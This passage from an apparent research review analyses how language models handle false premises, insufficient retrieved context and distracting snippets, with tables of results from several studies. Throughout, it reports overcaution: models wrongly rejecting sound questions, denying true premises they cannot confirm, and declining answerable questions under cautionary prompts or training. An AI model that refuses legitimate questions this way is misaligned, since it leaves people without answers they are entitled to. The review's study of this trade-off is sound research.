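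The separation between criterion and sensitivity is only approximate. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias the models' answers reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 comparisons where the rates had room to change, and sensitivity in three of them. When the prompt stated how common one answer was, some post-trained models adjusted their judgements by more than that figure justified. A cautionary instruction also implies, less precisely, that false premises are common, so models may overreact to it too.

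### The premise check in FreshPrompt

FreshPrompt provides the clearest early example of overcorrection. Vu and colleagues added the sentence "Please check if the question contains a valid premise before answering" to the prompt. The table gives strict scores, and the last column covers the correct-premise questions whose answers never change.

| Model and prompt | False premise | Correct premise | Never-changing facts |
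|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 36.3% | 62.5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with the premise check added | 59.7% | 27.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 71.0% | 77.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 with the premise check added | 77.4% | 74.2% | 89.7% |

Adding a premise check to FreshPrompt raised GPT-3.5's score on questions with false premises by 23.4 points but lowered it by 35.4 points on questions with correct ones. This drop erased nearly all of FreshPrompt's improvement over the 26.1% that GPT-3.5 had scored on correct premises without search or exemplars. On never-changing facts, its score fell below the 58.7% it had reached without search or exemplars. GPT-4 gained 6.4 points on false premises and lost 2.9 on correct ones.

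These losses include errors of every kind, because a reply can fail the strict score over one wrong detail. Minor details do not explain GPT-3.5's losses, however, because its relaxed accuracy also fell by 21 points overall, despite rising by 22.6 points on questions with false premises. Only a quarter of the questions have false premises, so relaxed accuracy on the others must have fallen by about 35 points. GPT-3.5 had therefore stopped giving the right main answer to many questions it had answered correctly before. Wrongful rejection is the most likely reason, since the only change was an instruction to look for false premises. But Vu and colleagues do not report how many of the failed replies rejected the question, and d′ and c cannot be calculated for this experiment without that number.

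### How common false premises must be for the check to help

Whether the premise check helps overall depends on how many questions have false premises. If that share is p, the check changes overall accuracy by

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

where the gain is on false premises and the loss is on correct ones. The change is zero when

p = loss / (gain + loss)

For GPT-3.5, this break-even share is 35.4 / (23.4 + 35.4), or about 60%. For GPT-4, it is 2.9 / (6.4 + 2.9), or about 31%. The check lowers a model's accuracy if false premises are rarer than its break-even share.

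False premises are usually too rare for the check to improve accuracy overall. In CREPE, a set of 8,400 questions from Reddit, human annotators found false premises in 25%. At that rate, the check would lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 21 points and GPT-4's by about half a point. False premises may be even rarer in questions put to chatbots. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found them in about 13% of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With so small a sample, the true share could easily be anywhere between 8% and 21%, but that whole range is below both break-even points.

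GPT-4's gain was only eight answers and its loss was 11, so a slightly different set of questions could have put the break-even share well above or below 31%. The calculation also assumes that the false premises in people's questions to a chatbot are about as easy to spot as those in FreshQA.

A larger omission is that it counts both errors as equally bad. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who asks whether penicillin is safe for treating the symptoms of a shellfish allergy. A model that accepts the premise could delay urgent treatment. Wrongly telling someone that Croatia has not adopted the euro is usually less serious. If accepting a false premise does w times as much harm as failing a sound question, the break-even share becomes

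p = loss / (w × gain + loss)

With w = 3, it falls to 13% for GPT-4 and 34% for GPT-3.5. A cautious medical service might therefore have had good reason to use the check with GPT-4, but little reason to use it with GPT-3.5. More objections are not always better in medicine, though, because denying a true statement about a drug can also hurt someone.

### Recent models still overcorrect when told to look for errors

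Qin and colleagues cite the FreshPrompt experiment to support the general claim that asking models to detect false premises makes them worse at answering questions with true premises. The experiment strongly supports this only for GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models with the same sentence, search results and examples.

The nearest substitute is a study by Wang and colleagues, who tested Gemini-3-Flash and several small open models on four sets of questions, each with both true and false premises. One set, Cancer-Myth, contains physician-checked questions built around common misconceptions about cancer, along with cancer questions that have true premises. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. A 5 required a clear correction with a good explanation if the premise was false, and an answer that did not question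 the premise at all if it was true.

The table shows Gemini-3-Flash's results on 100 Cancer-Myth questions of each kind, without retrieved text. Scores of 4 and 5 count as successes, including in the table's break-even calculation.

| Prompt | False premises corrected | Sound questions answered normally | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29% | 100% | |
| Instruction to look for errors before answering | 54% | 73% | 52% |
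| Separate step that asks whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 60% |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 25% | 52% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 97% | 13% |

The instruction in the second row is the closest to Vu and colleagues' premise check. It tells the model to identify any errors first, then reject the request if it finds any and fulfil it otherwise. With this instruction, Gemini-3-Flash corrected 25 more false premises but challenged or sidestepped 27 sound questions. The overcorrection persisted with web search on, when the model corrected 48% of false premises and answered 74% of sound questions normally.

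The separate step caused the most false objections. With it, Gemini-3-Flash corrected nearly every misconception, but it also flagged 94 of the 100 sound questions as resting on a false claim. A person asking about cancer would learn almost nothing from such an objection, because the model objected to sound questions about as often as to unsound ones.

For the last two rows, a program repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that scored best on practice questions. When all the practice questions had false premises, it produced a prompt that made the model object to most things. When some had sound premises, it produced a prompt with which the model corrected 21 more false premises than it did with the plain question, and wrongly rejected only three more sound ones. The trade-off is therefore worse for some prompts than for others.

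Wang and colleagues weighted the scores by the 13% share from WildChat and found that asking the plain question worked best and the separate step worst. This ranking counts a point on one scale as equal to a point on the other. It also favours the plain question, because the score for sound questions measures only whether a reply accepted the premise, so a confident wrong answer would still earn a 5. Gemini-3-Flash judged its own replies and could have favoured them. However, its scores agreed well with those of three graduate students, who marked replies from the three sets other than Cancer-Myth.

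Cancer myths are also unusually hard to spot. Another of the four sets, (QA)², takes its questions from a search engine. When Gemini-3-Flash was asked these questions plainly, with web search on, it corrected more than 80% of the false premises and left 99% of the sound questions unchallenged, so a premise check had little to improve. Adding the check as a separate step, without search, made the model reject 68% of the sound questions outright.

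### Treating unconfirmed claims as false

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested the fact-checking stage on its own. They gave models one assumption at a time, already extracted from its question, and asked whether it was true or false. Besides Cancer-Myth, they used Syn-QA², whose questions come in pairs that differ in one name. The false assumptions can be absurd. For example, one question asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

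In the table below, a verdict of "false" counts as an objection. The last two columns show values calculated from the published rates using the signal-detection formulas.

| Model and material | False assumptions judged false | True assumptions judged true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Cancer-Myth, four retrieved passages | 93% | 9% | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, Cancer-Myth, no passages | 93% | 33% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
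| Gemini-3-Flash, Syn-QA², no passages | 92% | 74% | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, Syn-QA², web search | 94% | 76% | 2.2 | −0.4 |

All four rows have nearly the same score on false assumptions, but sensitivity ranges from almost zero to fairly good. OLMo-3-7B judged 93% of false assumptions to be false, but also 91% of true ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. Gemini-3-Flash could tell them apart, especially outside medicine, but its threshold for calling something false was too low in every row.

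Wang and colleagues conclude that models reject assumptions they cannot confirm. This explanation fits the gap between the two tests, since a detail about cancer care is harder to confirm than a fact about a famous person. The format probably contributes too, because it requires the model to answer "true" or "false" even when it is uncertain.

Extra reasoning made overcorrection worse in several settings. With four retrieved passages on Syn-QA², turning on Gemini-3-Flash's reasoning lowered its score on true assumptions from 67.7% to 53.0% and raised its score on false ones from 95.0% to 95.7%. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find something that looks doubtful. With web search, reasoning made almost no difference.

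### Impossible problems with a calculable limit

Recent models do much better when they can work out whether a premise holds. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load would make the beam collapse or the speed would make the disk burst, so at least one requested quantity did not exist. The other half stayed within the limit.

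With no warning in the prompt, 11 of the 12 models raised no false alarms on 38 solvable problems. The other model, GPT-6-Luna, flagged 18 of them. Three of those 11 models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, also rejected all 38 impossible problems.

Yang and Wang then tried a prompt that awarded one point for a correct answer, deducted nine for a wrong one and gave zero for "cannot solve". With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both rejected all 18 impossible disk problems, up from five and nine respectively, and neither rejected any solvable ones. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of the 20 solvable beam problems, up from none.

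Part of Haiku's apparently severe overcorrection may be sensible caution. It had solved only 14 of those 20 beams correctly without the penalty. At that rate, answering every beam would lose points under the new rule and declining would lose none. A "cannot solve" could therefore mean that the problem was impossible or that Haiku was unlikely to get it right, and the scoring does not distinguish the two meanings.

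When Yang and Wang asked only whether a load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs in a new set, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 it received. Neither rejected a possible one. Asking about the premise separately worked without error here but failed badly on Cancer-Myth. The two tests used different models, but the difference in subject probably matters more. A model can use a formula to calculate the speed at which a disk bursts, but it has to know or look up whether an assumption about cancer care is true.

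A second paper shows why counting rejections can mislead. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of problems, each pair containing one possible and one impossible problem. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible problems and 14 of the possible ones, every time saying only that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. If the test had included only the impossible problems, the model would have seemed to catch a third of the flaws.

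The researchers also retested four models, replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the possible ones. Some of those failures may be calculation errors rather than wrongful rejections.

### Warnings that seem to cost nothing

Some studies report that a warning helps without an obvious side effect, but their measures can miss one. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, some with outdated answers and some with missing information. Their system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, described when a model should not answer directly. With this prompt, models abstained on a larger share of the unanswerable questions, with no significant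 loss of precision.

Precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, and it can stay the same while unjustified abstentions rise. Suppose a model faces 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and abstains on 50 of the first and five of the second. With a warning in the prompt, it abstains on 70 and seven. Precision is 91% in both cases, but the model abstains on 40% more answerable questions with the warning. The AbstentionBench result rules out a collapse like GPT-3.5's, where most of the extra objections would have been wrong, but it doesn't show that the false-alarm rate stayed flat. The models it covers, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also no longer current.

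Work on negation has the same gap. *This is not a Disimprovement* reports that its new prompts, which include warnings, raised accuracy by up to 25.14 points on items with negated distractors. That figure combines right and wrong objections, so it doesn't show how often models rejected true statements.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) started each model's reply with the words "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. Models then objected more often to false statements in requests for study materials or academic papers, and some objected as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true. In some cases, models also objected more often to true statements.

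### The choice of sound questions

A false-alarm rate also depends on which answerable questions a test includes. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tests geographical reasoning with questions generated from templates, some of which can produce either a true or a false premise. Qwen3.5-27B declined 13.6% of the answerable questions from those templates, about seven times the 1.9% it declined across all answerable questions in the test. A test with only ordinary questions would therefore understate how often the model rejects true premises in questions that resemble false-premise ones.

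*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an apparent counterexample, a small model that runs on the user's own device. It made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. The formulas give a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 1.5, which suggests that the model can tell the two kinds of question apart reasonably well but rarely objects. A warning might help such a model without making it refuse many more answerable questions. But if the 150 answerable questions were easy and looked nothing like the false ones, the true d′ is lower and the warning would cause more of these mistaken refusals.

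### Exemplars alone remain untested

There is much less evidence about exemplars than about instructions. Varshney and colleagues always combined their exemplars with a cautionary instruction. The separate step that made Gemini-3-Flash reject 94 sound questions about cancer also included exemplars, drawn from a pool of two false-premise and two sound questions for each test. Balanced exemplars therefore did not prevent overcorrection there, though it might have been worse without them. No recent study seems to have given a current model rebuttal exemplars without an instruction and scored true and false premises separately.

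Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on cancer questions with false premises and on sound questions from a general science test. The model then rejected all 100 sound questions about cancer. This training had included no sound questions about cancer, so the topic alone predicted that the model should object. Exemplars could teach the same shortcut if all the false premises were about one subject and all the true ones about another, so a study of exemplars should probably check for this.

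## Answering when the snippets do not contain the answer

A search can return accurate text about the right subject that still doesn't answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer must at least be the right kind of answer, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

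One example asks which country Ali lives in. A passage saying that Ali lives in Paris is about the right person and topic, but it is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a program can apply it without knowing that answer. A passage that states a wrong answer can therefore count as sufficient, though it causes a different problem for the model answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, applied the definition correctly to 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had labeled. The researchers then used Gemini to sort FreshQA's correct-premise questions and two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and Musique, by whether the accompanying text was sufficient. The text was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but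 for fewer than half of those in Musique.

### Retrieval lowered abstention in the models of 2024

Joren and colleagues found that three leading models abstained less often when they had retrieved text.

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

They suggest that any text in the prompt may make a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer. But these figures include questions whose text did contain the answer, and a model should stop abstaining on those. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where more than three quarters of the texts were sufficient, so most of the drop in its abstentions could be an improvement.

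The cases that people labeled by hand give a clearer view. In 52 of them, the text was insufficient.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

With sufficient text, the same models abstained in only 1.6% to 11.1% of cases. They abstained more often when the text was insufficient, but still gave many wrong answers. Joren and colleagues give no closed-book results for these 52 cases, so it is unclear whether the insufficient text made the models more or less likely to abstain than having no text.

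### Why models are often right without sufficient context

On the three larger sets, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose text didn't contain enough information to answer them. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from knowledge the models learned in training, since the models could answer many of the same questions without any text. Some correct answers remained after the researchers removed those questions, so this knowledge doesn't explain all of them.

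A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, or which of two bands has more members. In other cases the text gives part of the information and the model has to remember the rest. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, and the text lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles. A few of the "right" answers come from mistakes by the program that labeled the text or the one that graded the reply.

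A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose all the answers the model gets right anyway, so Joren and colleagues consider both whether the text is sufficient and how confident the model is when deciding whether to answer. Because a model can sometimes answer without sufficient text, researchers testing whether it recognizes that it lacks an answer need questions that neither the text nor the model's weights can settle.

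### Questions about facts newer than the documents

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) contains questions about the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new items and creatures. The search index held 2,642 pages from the game's wiki as they stood on March 31, 2025. Of the questions, 700 can be answered from those pages, and 300 cannot because they depend on pages that players created later. Each question begins with a short scenario, such as the player riding a horse toward a fence. These scenarios tend to lead the search to familiar but unhelpful pages.

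The researchers also checked whether models had learned the newer facts in training. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B had the highest accuracy on the unanswerable questions, at 19.8%. Its training data ends in June 2024, before any of the newer pages existed, so lucky guesses best explain even that score.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without thinking (the reasoning a model writes before its reply), for a total of 40 configurations. A single retrieval supplied five passages. In repeated retrieval, the model judged whether the passages were enough and could trigger up to two more rounds of retrieval. The table gives averages across the 40 configurations.

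| Questions | Response | No retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| | Denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| | Gave another answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable | Attempted an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| | Accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single retrieval made models abstain significantly more often on unanswerable questions in 38 of the 40 configurations, and on average they also attempted more of the answerable ones. The premise check, by contrast, made GPT-3.5 better at rejecting false premises but worse at answering questions with true premises.

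The signal-detection formulas lead to the same conclusion when H is the share of unanswerable questions on which models abstain and F is the share of answerable questions on which they abstain. Calculated from the averages, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 0.4 without retrieval to 2.1 with one retrieval. Repeated retrieval lowers it only slightly, to 1.9, and raises the threshold for abstaining (c) from about 0.9 to 1.1. These values are rough because averages over 40 configurations hide large differences between models.

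### Premise denial and the copper horse armor

One unanswerable question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the item's wiki page dates from July 2025, and the older pages describe only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Three models responded in different ways.

| Model | Retrieval | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | One | The text lists only other kinds of armor, and the model would need to know whether a copper kind exists | Abstention |
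| Qwen3 32B, thinking | One | Copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game", so it gives 0 points, while golden horse armor gives 7 | Premise denial |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | It gives 8 points | Invention |

Thakur and colleagues count only the first reply as correct. Qwen3's reply resembles a proper rebuttal of a false premise, and it would have been accurate in March 2025. But old pages can't show that an item is missing from the game today. A player who had just read about copper armor would notice the mistake, while an AI agent using the reply in a longer task might miss it. Gemini-3-Flash made a similar error when it rejected true assumptions about cancer that it could not confirm.

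Whether denials count as abstentions changes how models compare. Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions after one retrieval, and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. If denials counted too, the figures would be 72.0% for Command A and 73.9% for the Qwen3.5 models. The prompt did not say that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Adding that might prevent many denials, but Thakur and colleagues did not test it.

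Larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to how often models abstained on the unanswerable ones. The commercial models in the test were all smaller versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

### Thinking replaces some abstentions with denials

Without retrieval, turning thinking on significantly lowered abstention in eight of the 13 models and raised it in none. The average drop was 14 points. Thakur and colleagues compared each model's replies to the same question with thinking off and on, and found that 372 abstentions became denials while only 51 denials became abstentions. Just over half of the lost abstentions became denials, and the rest became attempted answers.

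Counting denials as abstentions would turn the average drop into a rise of 1.9 points. Thinking therefore mostly changed what models said when they declined to answer, not how often they declined. A model that writes out its reasoning may be more likely to move from "I have no record of this item" to "this item does not exist", but the experiment did not examine the reasoning.

With one retrieval, thinking had almost no effect on the average abstention rate, because abstention rose by 11.6 points across the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount across the other seven.

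### Why more searching reduced abstention

Models abstained significantly less often with repeated retrieval than with a single retrieval in 30 of the 40 configurations. One question was about the twelve "archetypes" of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to Minecraft after the cut-off. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three. With one retrieval, it found nothing about the creature and abstained. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, an older creature, and answered that the Magma Cube was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube and came in three sizes.

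More text gives a model more chances to find something that resembles an answer. On average, 11 models abstained 56.8% of the time with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated retrieval. The amount of text probably accounts for part of the drop. With repeated retrieval, the search queries also change and the model has to judge its own evidence, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

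More sophisticated retrieval didn't help either. When another model rewrote the query and a program reordered the results by relevance, average abstention across 12 models fell from 54.7% to 49.8%. Every model abstained less, though few of the individual drops were statistically significant. Removing the scenario from the questions raised abstention from 50.9% to 57.4% across ten models, probably because the search then returned fewer passages that fitted the scenario but not the question.

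Repeated retrieval raised accuracy on the answerable questions by only 0.8 points, because the first search had already found the passage with the answer for 91.0% of them. On harder questions, where the first search often fails, the extra rounds might be worth the loss of abstention.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

Retrieval reduced abstention in Joren and colleagues' experiment and raised it in Thakur and colleagues', but the two experiments differ in several ways.

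| | Joren and colleagues | Thakur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All have known answers, though the text may lack them | 700 have answers in the documents, and 300 depend on newer facts |
| Prompt with retrieved text | Use only the search results and end with "The answer is:" | Use the text or your own knowledge, and refuse if neither has the answer |
| Scoring of denials | "Invalid question" counts as abstention | Denials are a separate category and count as failures |
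| Abstention without retrieval | 34.4% to 100% | 17.1% on average for unanswerable questions |

The two studies' results differ mainly because they used different questions. Joren and colleagues' percentages cover only questions that have answers. On the answerable Minecraft questions, abstention also fell with one retrieval, from 9.4% to 2.7%. The studies therefore agree on answerable questions, and the rise in Thakur and colleagues' results comes from unanswerable ones, which Joren and colleagues did not ask.

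The prompts probably widened the gap. Joren and colleagues' prompt for retrieved text required an answer and didn't mention that the model could say it didn't know. Thakur and colleagues told models to refuse when they lacked the answer, both with and without retrieval. But the prompt can't explain everything. Joren and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B with prompts that allowed "I don't know" both with and without retrieval. With retrieval, its abstention rate fell from 29.8% to 11.8% on Musique but rose from 7.6% to 9.2% on HotpotQA.

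Counting denials as abstentions would change the size of the rise in the Minecraft test, but the average abstention rate would still rise with one retrieval, from 49.5% to 70.2%. The starting rates also affect how much the rates can change, and in which direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question without retrieval, so its rate could only fall, while most models in the Minecraft test started with low rates that could rise a lot.

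The two studies' results are closest on questions where the supplied text lacks the answer. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini abstained on 50.0% to 61.5% of the hand-labeled cases, and the Minecraft average with one retrieval was 56.4%. Thakur and colleagues' results are the better guide for questions that no available document can answer, because they measured abstention on the same questions with and without retrieval. Their results suggest that retrieval makes a model more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer, but that it still often fails to do so.

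### Unrelated text is easier to dismiss than related text

An earlier experiment suggests why the kind of text matters. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) told six models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. One of their tests, SQuAD2, includes questions that its writers altered so that the accompanying passage no longer answers them. The researchers asked these questions with the related passage, with no passage, and with a passage from another question chosen at random.

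| Model | Abstained with related passage | Abstained with no passage | Abstained with random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 66.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| Flan-T5 | 85.0% | 96.3% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2 | 82.0% | 70.3% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna | 64.9% | 60.2% | 96.6% |
| Mistral | 24.9% | 21.3% | 84.2% |

All six models abstained most often when given the random passage. An unrelated passage obviously doesn't answer the question. It is harder to tell that a related passage lacks the answer, because it shares names and topics with the question and offers a plausible answer. Search engines try to return related text, so ordinary search results are more likely to produce this harder case.

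Random text did not always make models abstain more. On the answerable questions in QASPER, a dataset about computer science papers, five of the six models abstained slightly less with random text than with no text. On BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biology and medicine, GPT-4o abstained on 45.7% of questions with no text and 0% with random text. Wen and colleagues found that random text made GPT-3.5 much more likely to answer "no". The model may have treated a passage that didn't mention a claim as evidence against the claim, much as Qwen3 did with the copper armor.

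### A broad category invites a specific guess

*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studies related passages that give only part of the answer by naming the broad category it belongs to. For example, a page might list the drug lovastatin as a treatment for hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) when the answer is a specific inherited form of it.

For one study, researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about which diseases a drug treats or which rule out its use. Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". The page in the prompt named the right disease, named only its family, or named neither. The main results cover the 481 questions where all the wrong diseases were close relatives of the right one.

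| Model | Abstained when page named the disease | Abstained when page named only the family | Abstained when page named neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 55.3% | 83.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5% | 18.1% | 45.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 75.0% |

When the page named only the family, 45.5% to 59.4% of these models' answers were right, compared with 83.7% to 95.0% when it named the disease.

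The three columns cover different facts, so the researchers also compared each result with the closed-book result for the same question. Pages that named neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 points on average, and pages that named only the family raised it by 14.7, about half as much. As in the Minecraft test, then, even partial information made these models abstain more often than they did with no page at all.

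To test the cause, Rayeed and colleagues edited 130 pages that named the disease. In one version they replaced its name with the name of the family it belongs to, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned it. Models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the sentences deleted. They answered correctly 12.3 points more often and incorrectly 5.1 points more often, so the family name helped them choose the right answer but also made them guess more. The facts on these pages were also better known, and the models could answer many of the questions without a page.

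Guessing was much less successful with animals and plants. The page on the American painted lady butterfly says its caterpillars eat plants of the genus *Antennaria*. All five options were *Antennaria* species, so the page could not help choose between them. All three models abstained without the page, but OLMo 2 and Granite each picked a wrong species when given it. Across all the species questions where the page named only a genus or family, 22% to 28% of answers were right, while random guessing among five species would give 20%.

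The multiple-choice format may make the problem look worse than it would be in conversation. When the researchers asked 120 questions without options, no model named the exact disease from a page that gave only its family, but 17.5% to 45.0% of replies named the family, such as "hyperlipidemia", which is vague but not false. The database behind the questions also has gaps. When asked what the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats, two models correctly chose Legionnaires' disease but were marked wrong because the database did not list that use. The results are most relevant when a task requires a specific entry, such as a diagnosis on a form.

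### What an instruction to abstain costs

Rayeed and colleagues tried adding a sentence that told models to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the page named only a broad category.

| Page | Average change in abstention |
|---|---|
| Names only the family | +15.2 points |
| Names neither | +14.0 points |
| Names the disease | +9.1 points |

The instruction reduced correct answers by 6.3 points on pages that named the disease, where it should have had no effect. It also did little to make the remaining guesses more reliable. With the instruction, 47.9% to 64.9% of answers were right on pages that named only the family.

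The averages combine models that responded very differently. OLMo 2's abstention rose from 18.1% to 56.3% on pages that named only the family, and from 7.5% to 27.4% on pages that named the disease, while Granite's hardly changed. Anyone adding such an instruction would need to test it on the model they plan to use.

Telling a model to answer only from the retrieved text can make it decline far more answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tried such a prompt on a sample of the Minecraft questions with six open models. Across the configurations, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the usual prompt, which let models use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable questions. Each prompt contained a single passage, and for more than half of the answerable questions that passage was not the one that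 supplied the answer, so many of the refusals followed the instruction correctly. Better retrieval would probably reduce the number of answerable questions declined.

Training a model to abstain produced a similar trade-off. Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to answer only from retrieved documents, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, up from 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model's accuracy on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined was 43.2%.

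## Being misled by wrong, irrelevant or conflicting snippets

Snippets can make a model abandon a correct answer that it would have given without them. Three faults in the retrieved text can cause this. The invented snippets below illustrate each fault for the question "When did Croatia adopt the euro?" (correct answer: January 2023).

| Fault | Retrieved text | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "Slovenia adopted the euro in January 2007." | "In 2007." |
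| Wrong | "Croatia adopted the euro in January 2021." | "In 2021." |
| Sources disagree | One page gives the kuna as Croatia's currency, and another reports the switch to the euro in 2023. | "Croatia still uses the kuna." |

The Slovenian snippet is true but irrelevant, and a careful reader can dismiss it without knowing anything about Croatia. The second snippet contains no sign that it is wrong, so only knowledge from elsewhere can expose the error. In the third case, the model can detect that the pages conflict, but it still has to determine which one is right.

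The prompt and a model's parametric knowledge both affect the same calculation of what comes next, and the stronger influence determines the output. The model has no separate stage for comparing the two. Some researchers have looked for attention heads that favour one or the other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work in which such heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, so adjusting a single head does not reliably steer a model toward either source.

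### Losing answers the model already had

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured how often retrieval makes a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. They wrote 14,000 questions about subjects of varying fame, judged by Wikipedia page views, and tested a version of GPT-3 on them with and without one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph. The figures in brackets show how often that paragraph contained the right answer.

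| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 24% of questions (83%) | 10% of questions (14%) |
| Wrong closed-book | 17% of questions (88%) | 49% of questions (11%) |

Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of the questions but turned right answers into wrong ones on another 10%, a net improvement of seven points. Without retrieval, GPT-3 had answered only 34% of the questions correctly, so it lost about three in ten of its correct answers. For most of those, the search had returned a paragraph that didn't contain the right answer.

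The losses fell mainly on well-known subjects, because GPT-3 could already answer questions about them. Retrieval had a clear advantage on obscure subjects. It doesn't always make answers about known facts worse, since FreshPrompt's ten search results improved GPT-4's answers even on facts that never change. Mallen and colleagues, by contrast, used one paragraph per question, which contained the answer only 42% of the time.

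### Better search can return more distracting text

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a score for how strongly an irrelevant passage misleads a model. They told the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacked the answer. For a question q and an irrelevant passage p, the distracting effect is

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

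A score near 1 means that the model is almost certain to answer anyway. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", one kind of distractor gives the birth date of Lincoln's son Robert. Other kinds describe a hypothetical situation, mention a wrong answer and deny it, or present one as only a possibility. The score can be high either because the passage misled the model or because the model ignored the instruction and answered from memory, so the researchers use it only to rank passages for the same question.

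Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results scored as more distracting than those further down. Adding a second program to reorder the results by relevance made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more distracting. This is probably because a good search program selects passages that resemble an answer, and that resemblance also misleads the language model. Even when the prompt contained the correct passage, adding a highly distracting one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

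Studies disagree about the effect of completely unrelated text. Amiraz and colleagues cite work by Cuconasu and others in which random passages did not reduce accuracy. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reviews the field and cites an experiment in which, in more than 60% of cases, six models did not use an answer they had learned in training, whether or not the added text was relevant. Instructions may account for some of the difference, because a model told to use only the supplied text is not supposed to answer from its training.

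### False text against a correct answer

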